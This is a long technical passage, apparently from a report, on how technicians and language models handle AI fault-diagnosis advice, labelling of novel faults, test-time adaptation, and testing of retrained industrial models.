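Workers who saw only the score did clearly worse than the model. With heatmaps, 19 of the 26 workers did better than the model, but the group's average balanced accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points higher than the model's. Rejecting one more defective board raises a worker's balanced accuracy by 1.8 points, so the average lead is equivalent to less than half a board per worker. The heatmaps didn't slow the workers down.

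Most of the mistakes came from overruling correct predictions. Workers who had only the score overruled 6.5 per cent of the model's correct predictions, or about 13 boards each, but accepted fewer than one wrong prediction each. By the formula above, they would do worse than the model if they overruled more than 2.2 per cent of its correct predictions. The heatmap group overruled 1.4 per cent, below its threshold of 2.5 per cent.

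The rates for overruling wrong predictions are less certain because the model made only five errors, flagging three good boards and missing two defective ones. Both the 86.4 per cent (95 of 110 decisions) and the 96.9 per cent (126 of 130) come from decisions about those five boards. Errors on other boards might have been much harder to notice.

The heatmap group also detected about the same share of defects as the model, 93.0 per cent against 92.9. These workers nearly always caught the two defective boards that the model had missed, so on average they must have approved about two other defective boards that the model had correctly flagged. A plant could prevent some of these mistakes by requiring a second look before anyone approves a flagged board.

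### Were the defects new?

Senoner and colleagues trained the model only on 200 images of good boards, so every missing, wrong or faulty component was new to it. In this respect, the experiment is a fair test of how people use advice about OOD cases.

The defects were probably not new to the workers, who had 13.8 years of experience on average and knew the products well. They also had a picture of the correct board beside each image. The experiment therefore shows that experienced people can check a model's warning about a defect missing from its training data, but not how they would handle a defect nobody had seen before. The workers also weren't asked to find the causes of the defects. Defects were more common than on a normal production line, which may have kept the workers more alert.

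The workers' experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the advice helped. An online version with 430 people from outside the trade included such a group. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 per cent without advice, 81.4 per cent with the score and 87.6 per cent with the heatmap. Even with the heatmap, these participants did worse than the model would have done alone.

### When a heatmap makes a wrong answer more convincing

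The same researchers ran a second experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for the model alone. However, the radiologists overruled 50.8 per cent of wrong predictions with a heatmap and 57.7 per cent without one. They also overruled fewer right predictions with a heatmap, 17.9 per cent compared with 27.6 per cent. The heatmap seems to have made them more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. As in the Siemens experiment, the model was wrong on only five images, so the drop in overruled wrong predictions could be partly chance.

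Heatmaps helped people reject wrong predictions about circuit boards but not about X-rays. This may be because people inspecting boards could check the marked area against the picture of a good board. Healthy chests differ too much from each other for such a comparison. Expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, because the online participants also overruled more wrong predictions about boards with a heatmap (79.1 per cent) than without one (65.8 per cent).

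The circuit-board heatmap also marked where the image differed from good boards, which people could check for themselves, while the X-ray heatmap marked the regions that contributed most to the classifier's answer. Highlighting a plausible region can make a wrong answer more convincing without providing any new evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Kim, found that explanations can make people accept advice regardless of whether it is correct.

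Much of the data in predictive maintenance is closer to the X-rays. A technician who sees a highlighted section of a vibration recording usually can't tell whether it is abnormal. Showing a healthy recording from the same machine at the same speed and load would make the highlight easier to check, but such a recording may not exist for a new operating condition.

Who appears to do better also depends on the measure. The published rates imply that radiologists with heatmaps judged about 79 per cent of the X-rays correctly, while the model judged 90 per cent correctly. The radiologists still had the higher balanced accuracy because they found 90.4 per cent of the images with lesions, compared with the model's 71.4 per cent. Their false alarms may be worth accepting if a missed lesion is much more harmful. A plant should likewise weigh missed faults against needless repairs before deciding whether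 its technicians improve on the model.

### Advice in a simulated control room

Control-room operators have to interpret advice while the plant is changing. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied this with a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the last:

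| Group | Alarm prioritisation | Procedures on screen | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 isolates the effect of alarm prioritisation, which here meant filtering out non-critical alarms. Comparing groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of AI support. Comparing groups 1 and 4 would combine both effects with that of better procedures, so a plant shouldn't use that comparison to justify buying an AI system.

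In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, from the same research programme, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report that participants who faced more alarms found the task more demanding and tended to have worse outcomes in the plant. This correlation is weak evidence that prioritising or filtering alarms would help, because handling a fault badly also sets off more alarms.

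Abbas and colleagues tested AI support by comparing two groups, 47 participants in total. All had on-screen procedures, and about half also had AI suggestions. The AI system combined two models. The first, a cause-and-effect diagram built from expert knowledge, identified the likely fault and the relevant step of the procedure. The second, trained by trial and error on the simulator, recommended an exact setting for the controller.

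Participants with AI support reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately, faced fewer alarms and found the task less demanding. But the outcomes for the plant were nearly the same in both groups, and the overall performance score was higher without AI support. The comparison was exploratory and averaged scores over three quite different scenarios, so it is only a rough estimate of the effect.

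#### Did AI support improve situation awareness?

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. The researchers measured it in two ways. For the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rated the situation and their own understanding of it. For the Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM), they answered questions about monitoring, planning and intervention while thinking aloud.

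The paper's abstract reports that AI support increased situation awareness, but its results section reports lower SART and SPAM scores in the group with AI and describes that group's awareness as lower. The abstract may refer to a different comparison. Among participants with AI support, those who followed the suggestions more closely had higher SPAM scores. Following the advice may have improved their awareness, or participants who understood the plant better may have found the advice easier to follow.

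The SART result is also hard to interpret because of how the researchers calculated it. The usual formula is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much the person has available. Abbas and colleagues used only demand minus supply. A lower value could therefore mean that AI support made the situation easier, which would fit the lower workload, rather than that people understood it less well. With about two dozen people in each group and such unclear measures, the experiment doesn't settle whether AI support raises or lowers awareness.

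Participants with AI support opened fewer of the displays showing individual parts of the plant. Eye tracking showed that they also looked more at the suggestion than at the written procedure. This saves time when the advice is right, but participants would most easily notice wrong advice by checking those displays and the procedure.

#### The advice was never wrong

The three scenarios were a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply and a failed temperature controller. All three appear to have been within the AI system's knowledge, and the on-screen procedures covered every alarm. The researchers treated the recommended control settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. The study therefore can't measure overreliance, because measuring it requires some wrong advice.

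The third scenario came closest to an unfamiliar fault. Participants first tried to lower the temperature by adjusting the cooling water. When this failed, they had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the fault on site. Abbas and colleagues report that participants with AI support struggled to follow the exact recommendations and recover the plant during the resulting flood of alarms.

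To test out-of-distribution cases, researchers could remove one fault from the AI system's knowledge while keeping that fault in the simulator. Some participants would then receive confident but wrong advice, and the researchers could measure how long they took to notice. Anyone assessing a supplier's operator trial should ask whether it included such a case.

### Language models above diagnostic tools

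A plant can also put a language model between its diagnostic tools and its technicians. The language model reads a specialist model's answer, a summary of the sensor readings and perhaps the maintenance records, then gives a single diagnosis. Like a person using machine advice, it has to decide when to rely on the specialist model.

Kim's comparison on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, a single-author preprint from October 2026, tested seven current language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each language model diagnosed every run twice without help, so that random changes in its answers wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the advice, and then once more with the specialist's answer. Average accuracy rose from 64.7 per cent without help to 77.4 per cent with the specialist's answer, but the specialist alone reached 83.3 per cent.

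The seven language models and 150 runs give 1,050 cases. The counts below, some of them derived from the published totals, show where the combination went wrong.

| Which answer was right at first | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

In the 140 cases in the second row, which Kim calls missed corrections, the specialist was right but the language model kept or gave a wrong answer. The 15 cases in the third row are harmful acceptances, in which the language model gave up a right answer after seeing the specialist's wrong one. In 14 of the 15, the plant was running normally and the language model copied the specialist's false alarm. An evaluation that counted only harmful acceptances would have missed the more common error, which was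 failing to use correct advice.

Perfect routing would have raised accuracy to 92.8 per cent. The possible gain may be smaller with other specialists, because Kim picked one that disagreed with the language models often enough to make the test informative. The language models were also told that the specialist's answer was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged them to discount it.

The averages don't show how widely individual models differed. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the specialist's 58 corrections but kept only 3 of its own 12 right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers in that situation but accepted none of 15 corrections. A plant that replaces one language model with another could therefore go from relying too much on the specialist to wrongly overriding it, even if both models are similarly accurate on their own.

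Instructions reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and did not improve accuracy. When Kim told the language models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either, harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. Adding each model's own earlier diagnosis eliminated harmful acceptances, but raised missed corrections to 215 and lowered accuracy to 72.2 per cent. Setting four of the models to reason for longer raised their unaided accuracy by 5.2 points, but raised their accuracy with the specialist's answer by only 2.2 points, which may be due to chance.

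Better physical evidence helped in one test. For the Case Western Reserve bearings, Kim calculated the frequencies at which damage to each part should cause vibration and gave the language models the signal strength at those frequencies. Six of the seven models then abandoned fewer correct answers when given wrong advice. Grouping the Tennessee Eastman readings by section of the plant did not help, probably because it only rearranged the same numbers. Engineers who build such an assistant should therefore give it measurements that help distinguish the possible faults, and should always compare its accuracy with that of the specialist alone.

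### Faults that are not on the list

In the Tennessee Eastman test, the language models had to choose among normal operation and five faults. A novel fault would fall in the table's last row, where neither source is right. The models found the right answer in only 3 of the 76 cases in that row, even though it was on the list. A novel fault would not be on the list, so they couldn't have named it.

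*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It uses PCA to detect a fault in the Tennessee Eastman simulation and select the sensors that contribute most to the alarm. A language model then proposes a cause and explains it to the operator. The researchers ran the tool with a list of past root causes, and again without the list to imitate previously unseen faults. The language models often gave plausible explanations in both situations, but they sometimes invented facts and depended heavily on the sensors PCA selected.

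That dependence matters because the sensor with the largest contribution isn't always the faulty one. A fluent explanation built on the wrong sensors may be harder to doubt than a bare list of numbers. The language models' training data may also have included descriptions of these much-studied faults. Leaving the causes out of the instructions wouldn't remove that information, so the results may be better than they would be for a fault no one has seen before.

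Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic4PDM*, describe a system with stricter rules for handling evidence. Several language models compare a recording with the most similar labelled example of each known fault. If the answer is still unclear, one of them requests further measurements from a set of 25 analysis tools. Ordinary software with fixed rules controls this process:

1. The language model states which properties of the signal are still unclear.
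2. The software offers tools that measure those properties.
3. The language model commits to a set of tools before seeing any of their results.
4. The software tests each tool on labelled examples. A result counts as support for a fault only if the tool passes this test, and otherwise serves only as a suggestion.
5. The software checks the proposed diagnosis and marks it as admitted or not admitted.

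Committing in advance makes it harder for the language model to keep running tools until one supports the answer it already favours. The system outperformed the other methods Nguyen and colleagues tested on bearing and motor faults and on an industrial dataset from a customer. Most of the researchers work for the company FPT, and the bearing and motor tests used selected challenges, so independent tests would be valuable.

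The system always names a known fault, even when the fault is novel. The "not admitted" mark may warn people that the name is unreliable, but it could equally result from a noisy recording of a familiar fault. The mark, like a novelty warning, should appear before the fault's name on a technician's display.

### The wider record of people working with AI

The Siemens workers without heatmaps did worse than the model alone, and such results are common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as most diagnosis does.

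The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two tended to improve on people's results when people were better, but to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. The formula for overruling a model helps explain the second finding, because an accurate model makes few errors for people to correct and gives many right answers that they might wrongly overrule.

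This could be encouraging for novel faults, which a classifier can't name. But the experiments mostly compared people and AI on tasks with known answers, and nobody knows beforehand whether a person or the model will do better on a particular new fault. A model's poor performance on new faults also doesn't show that people are good at diagnosing them.

The Siemens heatmap group may be an exception to the average loss, though it outperformed the model only slightly. It outperformed the score-only group by much more, and its workers could check the advice immediately against a physical standard. This suggests that plants should put more effort into making advice easy to check than into persuading people to trust or distrust it.

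### A routine for checking advice

A technician can check advice on an unfamiliar fault by first forming their own judgement, then reading the advice, and then looking for a physical test that could refute it. If the plant is near a limit, the technician should stabilise it before doing any of this.

Before opening the machine's advice, the technician writes a few lines giving the most likely cause, an alternative, and a reading that would count against each. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting AI advice, including one in which they decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance, although people liked them less. The participants weren't technicians, so the effect in a plant may differ. Making a diagnosis before seeing the advice also gives people regular practice.

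The technician should then look at the advice, starting with the novelty score, since a high score makes the named fault doubtful. Next, the technician should check which readings the advice depends on. If the technician and the model both relied on the same faulty thermometer, their agreement doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

An early judgement can also make people reluctant to revise it. The language models that received their own earlier diagnosis missed many more corrections, and people may react similarly. When the advice differs from the technician's judgement, neither should be accepted automatically.

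**The next step is to seek a test that could refute the advice.** The best test uses evidence the model didn't have. Suppose a reactor's temperature reads three degrees too high and the model's advice is that the thermometer has failed. Holding a separate thermometer against the vessel might settle the question, but looking at the same temperature curve again can't.

Suppose the technician thinks the advice that the installed thermometer has failed is 70 per cent likely to be right. A hand-held thermometer will show a normal temperature 95 per cent of the time if the installed one has failed, and 10 per cent of the time if the reactor really is hotter. A normal reading then raises the probability of a failed thermometer from 70 to 96 per cent, and a high reading lowers it to 11 per cent. The technician should decide what each result would mean before taking the measurement, because a disappointing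 reading is easy to explain away afterwards. The software in *Agentic4PDM* requires its language model to do the same.

If the test rules out both the advice and the technician's own idea, the technician starts looking for an unlisted cause. The handover note should record that the test ruled out the fault named by the model. Otherwise, that name may stay on the screen and mislead the next person.

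Workers with ten seconds per circuit board cannot do all this for every board, but a plant can reserve the routine for high novelty scores and for cases where the person and the model disagree. At Siemens, workers with heatmaps disagreed with the model on about 8 of 200 boards. Each worker made 2.9 mistakes on average, about 2.7 of them on those 8 boards, so a second check of the disagreements alone could have caught nearly all the mistakes. Catching the rest, where the worker and the model agreed on a wrong answer, would have required another check, such as an electrical test of the finished board.

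## Turning a diagnosis into labels and a retrained model

Once technicians have diagnosed and repaired a new kind of fault, the plant has a first example of it. The model can learn from that example only if someone records it accurately, and one example is rarely enough to retrain a model safely.

Suppose plastic debris has partly blocked the reactor's cooling-water line. The classifier predicts a worn pump, so the mechanics fit a new pump and flush the line while it is open. The temperature returns to normal, and someone closes the work order with the note "Replaced pump, OK now".

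### What to record

A label based on that work order would teach the model that these readings mean a worn pump, which is the mistake the classifier has just made. A useful work order separates what people observed from what they concluded:

| Field | Poor work order | Useful work order |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | (blank) | Temperature 3 °C above its previous maximum; cooling-water flow down by a fifth; high pressure after the pump |
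| Cause | Replaced pump | Plastic debris in the cooling line; old pump undamaged |
| Confirmation | OK now | Photograph of the debris; old pump delivered its full flow on a test bench |
| Time affected | Opened 4 March, 06:00 | Flow low from 3 March, 14:10, until 4 March, 09:30 |
| Source | (blank) | Mechanic found the debris and process engineer agreed; both had seen the model's answer |

The bench test matters because the mechanics replaced the pump and flushed the line at the same time. If the old pump still delivers its full flow, it probably wasn't the problem.

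The labels also depend on when the fault began. If a data scientist labels readings as faulty only from the moment the work order was opened, the faulty readings from the previous 15 hours and 50 minutes are labelled normal. At one reading every 30 seconds, that adds 1,900 faulty readings to the normal training data. When nobody knows exactly when a fault began, it is safer to leave the doubtful hours out of training. The plant should also save the raw readings straight away, since plant databases often compress old data.

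### Label quality in real maintenance records

Real work orders often lack this information. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, studied 16,316 maintenance records from 280 wind turbines. In 1,251 of them, nobody had recorded which system the work concerned. One technician described replacing worn brake pads but left the "action taken" field empty. Another entry gave the action only as "Repair", although the text described removing corrosion from the pipes between a gearbox and its cooler.

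The researchers used a language model to fill in and correct the fields. It assigned a failure mode, such as "brake pads worn", to 71.5 per cent of the records and left 21.1 per cent without one for lack of information. The remaining 7.4 per cent described work that didn't involve a failure, such as scheduled lubrication. The unresolved records had a median length of 20 words, so short texts weren't the main problem. Many contained only an alarm notice or a phrase such as "work completed". A record such as "replaced pump" isn't a diagnosis because, as Malyi and colleagues point out, replacing a part doesn't establish what condition it was in.

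One of the researchers then checked 800 records against the original text. He approved 87.7 per cent of the specific failure-mode labels, but only 46.7 per cent of the cases that the language model had left unresolved. Many of the unresolved records contained enough information for at least a broad label, or described work without a failure, so the unresolved share overstates how many records are useless. The check was limited because it relied on a single reviewer, who compared the labels with the text and not with the turbine. He would therefore have approved a label based on a clearly written but wrong diagnosis.

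Processing all the records cost 369 dollars, so a plant can afford to clean up its old records this way. But about one failure mode in eight would be wrong or unsupported, and the language model can't recover an observation that nobody wrote down. In one case, an alarm and an improvement after a replacement were evidence of a defect in a generator bearing, but the model added a specific type of fatigue that the text didn't support.

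*Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, by Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, helps explain why technicians leave such poor records. It breaks data entry into steps and lists what can go wrong at each. A technician may wait too long to write down a symptom and forget it, or may never have seen such symptoms before. The software may have no matching problem code, or the technician may stop searching and choose the closest familiar one. Most of these errors are more likely with a novel fault. The paper also gives a probability for each error, but these are general expert estimates for similar mental tasks, not rates measured on real work orders.

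Choosing "miscellaneous" and typing an explanation may be the most accurate way to record a novel fault, although Sexton and colleagues treat it as an error because software can't easily analyse the result. A plant could offer "not on this list" as a proper option, require a description with it, and have an engineer review those entries every week to add new codes. Setting aside working time for data entry, as the paper recommends, would probably also help.

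### Do two people give the same label?

Even careful people can label the same case differently. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two inspectors each reject 10 of the same 100 parts, but only 6 parts are rejected by both. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 parts they both accept, or 92 per cent of the parts. If each had rejected 10 parts at random, they would have agreed on 82 per cent on average, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

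In *Agreement Behavior of Isolated Annotators for Maintenance Work-Order Data Mining*, by Hastings, Sexton and colleagues, six experts each spent about half an hour tagging words from excavator work orders. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for standardising the wording, such as treating "broke" and "broken" as the same term, and 0.66 for deciding whether a word described an item, a problem or a solution. They disagreed most about which words to mark as "unknown". Some also kept "hose" and "line" as separate terms, while others merged them.

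This experiment measured agreement about words, and agreement about a worn part or an unfamiliar curve may be lower. Rožanec and colleagues describe visual inspection as subjective and inconsistent between inspectors, but don't measure the inconsistency. A plant can measure it by having two inspectors label the same hundred parts. If their kappa is low, the defect definitions probably need work before anyone retrains a model on the labels.

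### Biases in feedback

Labels from daily operation can be individually correct and still give a misleading picture of the model.

**People mostly review the cases the model flags.** Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, the model flags 200, and reviewers find that 10 of those are defective. After 20 days, the plant has records of the 200 defects the model caught, but no count of the ones it missed.

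The remedy is to review some unflagged cases at random. If an inspector also checks 100 of the 9,800 unflagged parts each day, each defect found represents about 98 among the unflagged parts. Two such defects in 20 days would mean about 196 missed, so the model would be catching only about half of all defects. With so few found, the 95 per cent range for missed defects runs from about 24 to 708, and the model could be catching anywhere from 22 to 89 per cent of defects. This estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming that the model catches everything, and more checks would narrow the range.

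If a model predicts that a bearing will fail within a month and the plant replaces it, nobody can observe whether the prediction was right. Labelling every replaced bearing as faulty would train the model on its own alarms, so technicians should examine the removed parts. If they find damage on 30 of 50 replaced bearings, the plant has avoided 20 wrong labels. To learn how long a bearing would have lasted, engineers can run it to failure on a test rig. Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, they can also leave a few flagged parts in service and monitor them closely. Otherwise, they should label the prediction "repaired, outcome unknown".

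**A reviewer who has seen the model's answer tends to repeat it.** In the X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists overruled only about half of the model's wrong predictions. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and reviewers correct 5 of those errors and accept the rest, the model agrees with 95 of the 100 labels, so its accuracy appears to be 95 per cent when it is 90. The 5 wrong labels also go into the next round of training and reinforce the same errors.

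The remedy is a blind second label from someone who sees the readings and photographs but not the model's answer or the first label. A third person settles any disagreement. For routine cases, it may be enough to relabel a random sample of perhaps 5 per cent. Every label for a novel fault should be checked this way because there are so few of them.

### Choosing which cases to label

People can't label everything, so many plants could benefit from active learning, a method in which the model helps choose the cases. It usually works as follows:

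1. Train the model on the labels available so far.
2. Run it on a collection of unlabelled cases.
3. Choose the cases about which the model is least certain, such as those it gives 52 per cent for one fault and 48 per cent for another.
4. Have a person label them.
5. Retrain the model, and repeat until further labels no longer improve its accuracy on separate test cases.

Labelling an uncertain case usually teaches the model more than labelling another obvious one. Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2021), in *Streaming Machine Learning and Online Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection*, tested this with inspection data from Philips. Averaged over their tests, active learning cut labelling effort by almost 15 per cent in the worst case while keeping accuracy acceptable. Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products*,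 compared three ways of choosing cases on Philips data and also reduced the effort without making the models worse. In the later work, Rožanec and colleagues add that the saving depends on the product, the unlabelled images and the method of choosing among them.

These savings apply to routine inspection, but active learning can be a poor way to find novel faults. If a classifier confidently mistakes a new kind of bearing damage for a known fault, the method never sends that recording to a person. The labelled data then accumulate borderline cases of known faults and no examples of the new one.

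A plant can reduce this risk by dividing its labelling budget. Of 100 labels a week, for example, 60 might go to uncertain cases, 20 to cases with high novelty scores and 20 to cases chosen at random. The random share is a check on the other two, but it will usually miss rare faults. Twenty random picks have only a 2 per cent chance of including new damage that appears in 10 of 10,000 cases, compared with a 64 per cent chance of including an error that affects 5 per cent of cases. The selected cases should also differ from one another, because 20 images of the same scratch teach the model little more than one does.

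#### Labelling interactively

A plant that starts without any labels can use an interactive method. Theissler, Kraft and colleagues, in *VIAL-AD*, propose one in which an expert works with three models in turn:

1. The first model needs no labels. It suggests as anomalies the data points that lie in unusually sparse regions, and the expert confirms or overrules each suggestion.
2. The second model learns a boundary around the remaining normal data. The expert corrects its suggestions in the same way.
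3. Once the plant has collected enough anomalies, a third model trains on both normal and abnormal examples.

The expert sees the data as a scatter plot and can label a single point or a whole region. This is quick, but reducing dozens of sensor readings to two dimensions distorts the data, and the expert may not be able to tell what an empty region means physically. Showing the original readings for a selected point helps.

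Theissler and colleagues also warn of "manual overfitting", in which an expert who can see the accuracy after every change may start choosing labels that raise it over correct ones. They recommend testing on data the expert never sees, ideally using each test set only once. They built a prototype but hadn't yet tested it with users, so we don't know how well experts would work with it.

### Is retraining the right response?

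One good record of the blocked line doesn't necessarily justify a new model. Other changes are often quicker and need fewer examples:

| Change | When it suits | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | Few examples, but engineers understand the physics | If flow is low and pressure after the pump is high, suggest a blockage |
| Add a sensor | The existing readings can't separate the causes | Fit a pressure gauge after the pump if there isn't one |
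| Restrict the model | It fails in a situation that people or software can recognise | Hide the answer "worn pump" whenever the pressure reading is missing |
| Retrain | Many confirmed and varied examples | Wait for blockages in different places and operating conditions |

Retraining can't help a model distinguish between faults that look the same in its inputs. Suppose a plant measures only the cooling-water flow and has seen ten worn pumps and one blocked line, all with the same drop in flow. The model can do no better than predict "worn pump" every time, which is right in 10 of 11 cases but always misses the blockage. Adding a pressure gauge would make it possible to tell the two faults apart.

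A rule can work after a single case because it relies on physics that engineers already understand. But a rule with a fixed flow limit may become wrong when the plant changes its pump, and many old rules can contradict each other, so each rule should have an owner and a review date.

Two other responses need no change to the model. The plant can fit a strainer that stops debris from entering the line, which may be better than detecting the next blockage. Engineers can also store the case in the library of known faults, so that the next person who receives a similar referral can compare the two.

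If the unfamiliar case turns out instead to be a new operating condition, retraining is usually the right response, because there is plenty of data to train on. A plant that starts making a hotter product, for example, will record thousands of normal readings within days. Some models can do part of the retraining automatically.

### Models that adapt while they run

In run-time adaptation, also called test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to incoming data without waiting for labels. A simple version keeps updating the averages used to standardise the model's inputs. If the new product makes everything three degrees hotter, the average rises by three degrees and the alarms stop.

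The danger is that a slow fault also raises the average. Suppose deposits on the cooling surface make the reactor 0.2 °C hotter each day. The monitoring model raises an alarm when the temperature is more than 3 °C above its baseline, and every day it moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards the latest reading. The gap between reading and baseline then settles at

0.2 / 0.1 = 2 °C

and the alarm never sounds. After 60 days, the reactor is 12 °C hotter. A fixed baseline would have given an alarm just after day 15. With these settings, the model will never detect any fault that develops more slowly than 0.3 °C a day.

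Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, try to avoid this by separating the plant's settings from its measurements. Their method, TARD, trains an autoencoder on normal data and then freezes it. A small second network learns how the expected measurements change with the settings, such as the air and water flows that operators choose. Only this second network adapts during operation, and it uses only the settings. A new setting can therefore change the expected measurements, while a fault that affects only the actual measurements should still stand out.

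The researchers tested the method on data from two flow facilities, where experimenters had caused nine faults on purpose. The AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on average. The gains varied widely:

| Fault | Without adaptation | With TARD |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted flow | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Air leakage | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Blocked separator input | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Open bypass | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Blocked air line | 0.61 | 0.61 |

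For the blocked air line, the paper reports another measure, the F1 score, which rose from 0.43 to 0.70. The F1 score combines the share of faulty readings detected with the share of alarms that are correct. This gain means little because the fault was present for about two thirds of the recordings, so a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would score about 0.80.

A simpler method that adapts to all the incoming data did worse on air leakage than no adaptation, with an F1 score of 0.36 against 0.62. Sun and Fink warn that such methods can learn to treat faulty data as normal, which may have happened here.

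TARD has a similar weakness in its settings. The air and water flows come from flow meters, so if a meter slowly drifts, the second network may treat the false reading as a new operating condition. The method also needs readings from the new condition before it can adapt (2,500 in one facility and 500 in the other), and it assumes that all of them are normal. The researchers knew this in the experiments because they had caused the faults themselves, but in a plant somebody has to check that the readings are normal.

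#### Where a person must confirm the change

A process engineer should confirm that a change is harmless before the model treats it as normal. For a planned change, this is easy. The engineer checks the production schedule, makes sure the equipment is healthy, and approves a period of data for adapting the model.

Slow changes are harder because there is no obvious moment to ask the engineer. One solution is to keep a copy of the last approved baseline and stop the adaptation when the current baseline has moved too far from it. If the limit in the reactor example is 3 °C, adaptation stops on day 24, and the engineer can look for deposits before approving any more. Running the fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one would give a warning nine days earlier, but it would also raise an alarm for every new product.

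The engineer should compare the data with the last approved baseline, not with yesterday's data. Otherwise, the engineer can approve a slow fault in small steps, just as the model would adapt to it.

### Forgetting old faults

Training a model on new data can make it less accurate under the conditions it was originally trained on. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a severe case in *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions*. They trained a classifier on data from an electric motor at two loads, then ran it at two new loads and again at the original two. As it ran, the classifier retrained itself using its own confident predictions as labels.

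One of the three faults was dynamic eccentricity, in which the gap between the motor's rotating and fixed parts varies as the motor turns. In tests with this fault, the classifier's accuracy fell from between 0.87 and 0.98 without adaptation to between 0.43 and 0.70 with adaptation on new data alone. The model did well on the other two faults, so an average over all three would have hidden part of the problem.

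In some of the tests, the model may have simply labelled everything as healthy. The motor was healthy for the first 70 per cent of the data in those tests, and the accuracy was almost exactly 0.70, the same result that labelling everything as healthy would give.

Wang and colleagues prevented this with replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. They kept 100 labelled examples of each fault at each original load, and accuracy rose to about 0.99 or higher. Replay is just as useful when engineers retrain a model by hand, so recordings of a fault are worth keeping even if it hasn't occurred for years.

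The model had already been trained on every type of fault in this experiment. If a new type had appeared and the classifier had mislabelled it with high confidence, the model would have been retrained on the wrong label. A plant should therefore keep cases with high novelty scores out of automatic retraining until a person has labelled them.

### Testing with very few examples

Suppose the plant eventually has enough blockages to retrain the model and sets five aside for testing. If the new model catches all five, how often might it still miss a blockage?

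If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n test examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five examples, the bound is 45 per cent. A model that misses 45 per cent of blockages would still pass this test one time in twenty. To show that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, the plant needs 59 examples without a miss.

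| Test examples, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss raises the requirement from 59 examples to 93. If a blockage occurs once every 50 days, collecting 59 examples takes about eight years.

The examples must also be independent. Engineers can cut the recording of one blockage into 500 segments, but the segments all come from the same debris in the same place, so they count as closer to one example than to 500. For the same reason, segments from one event should not be split between the training data and the test data.

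With only five blockages in total, the plant can't set them all aside for testing. It can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each has been the test case once. Engineers can also stage blockages with a partly closed valve, which may produce 59 runs within a few weeks, although real debris may behave differently.

In most plants, the new model will go into use before anyone has proved it can reliably detect the new fault. It should therefore show "blocked line" as a suggestion to check, and the novelty score and the engineers' rule should stay in place. The line may still be blocked when the suggestion doesn't appear.

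### Releasing the new model

Before release, engineers should run regression tests, which check that a change hasn't damaged something that used to work. Overall accuracy isn't enough to show this. Suppose the old model is right on 190 of 200 stored cases and the new one on 192. The new model might have corrected all 10 of the old errors and introduced 8 new ones. If those 8 are all ball faults in bearings, the plant has gained two correct answers but may have lost its warning for a dangerous fault. Engineers should compare the models case by case and set a minimum accuracy for each known fault in each operating condition.

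The next step is shadow running, in which the new model receives live data but its output doesn't affect the plant. The old model stays in use, and people examine the cases where the two models' outputs differ. At 7.2 false alerts a day, as in the earlier example, two weeks produce about 100, enough to show whether the new model raises many more than the old one. Two weeks are much less useful for testing detection. If novel faults occur at random, on average once every 50 days, the chance of seeing even one in two weeks is 24 per cent. Engineers can partly make up for this by running the new model on recordings of past faults.

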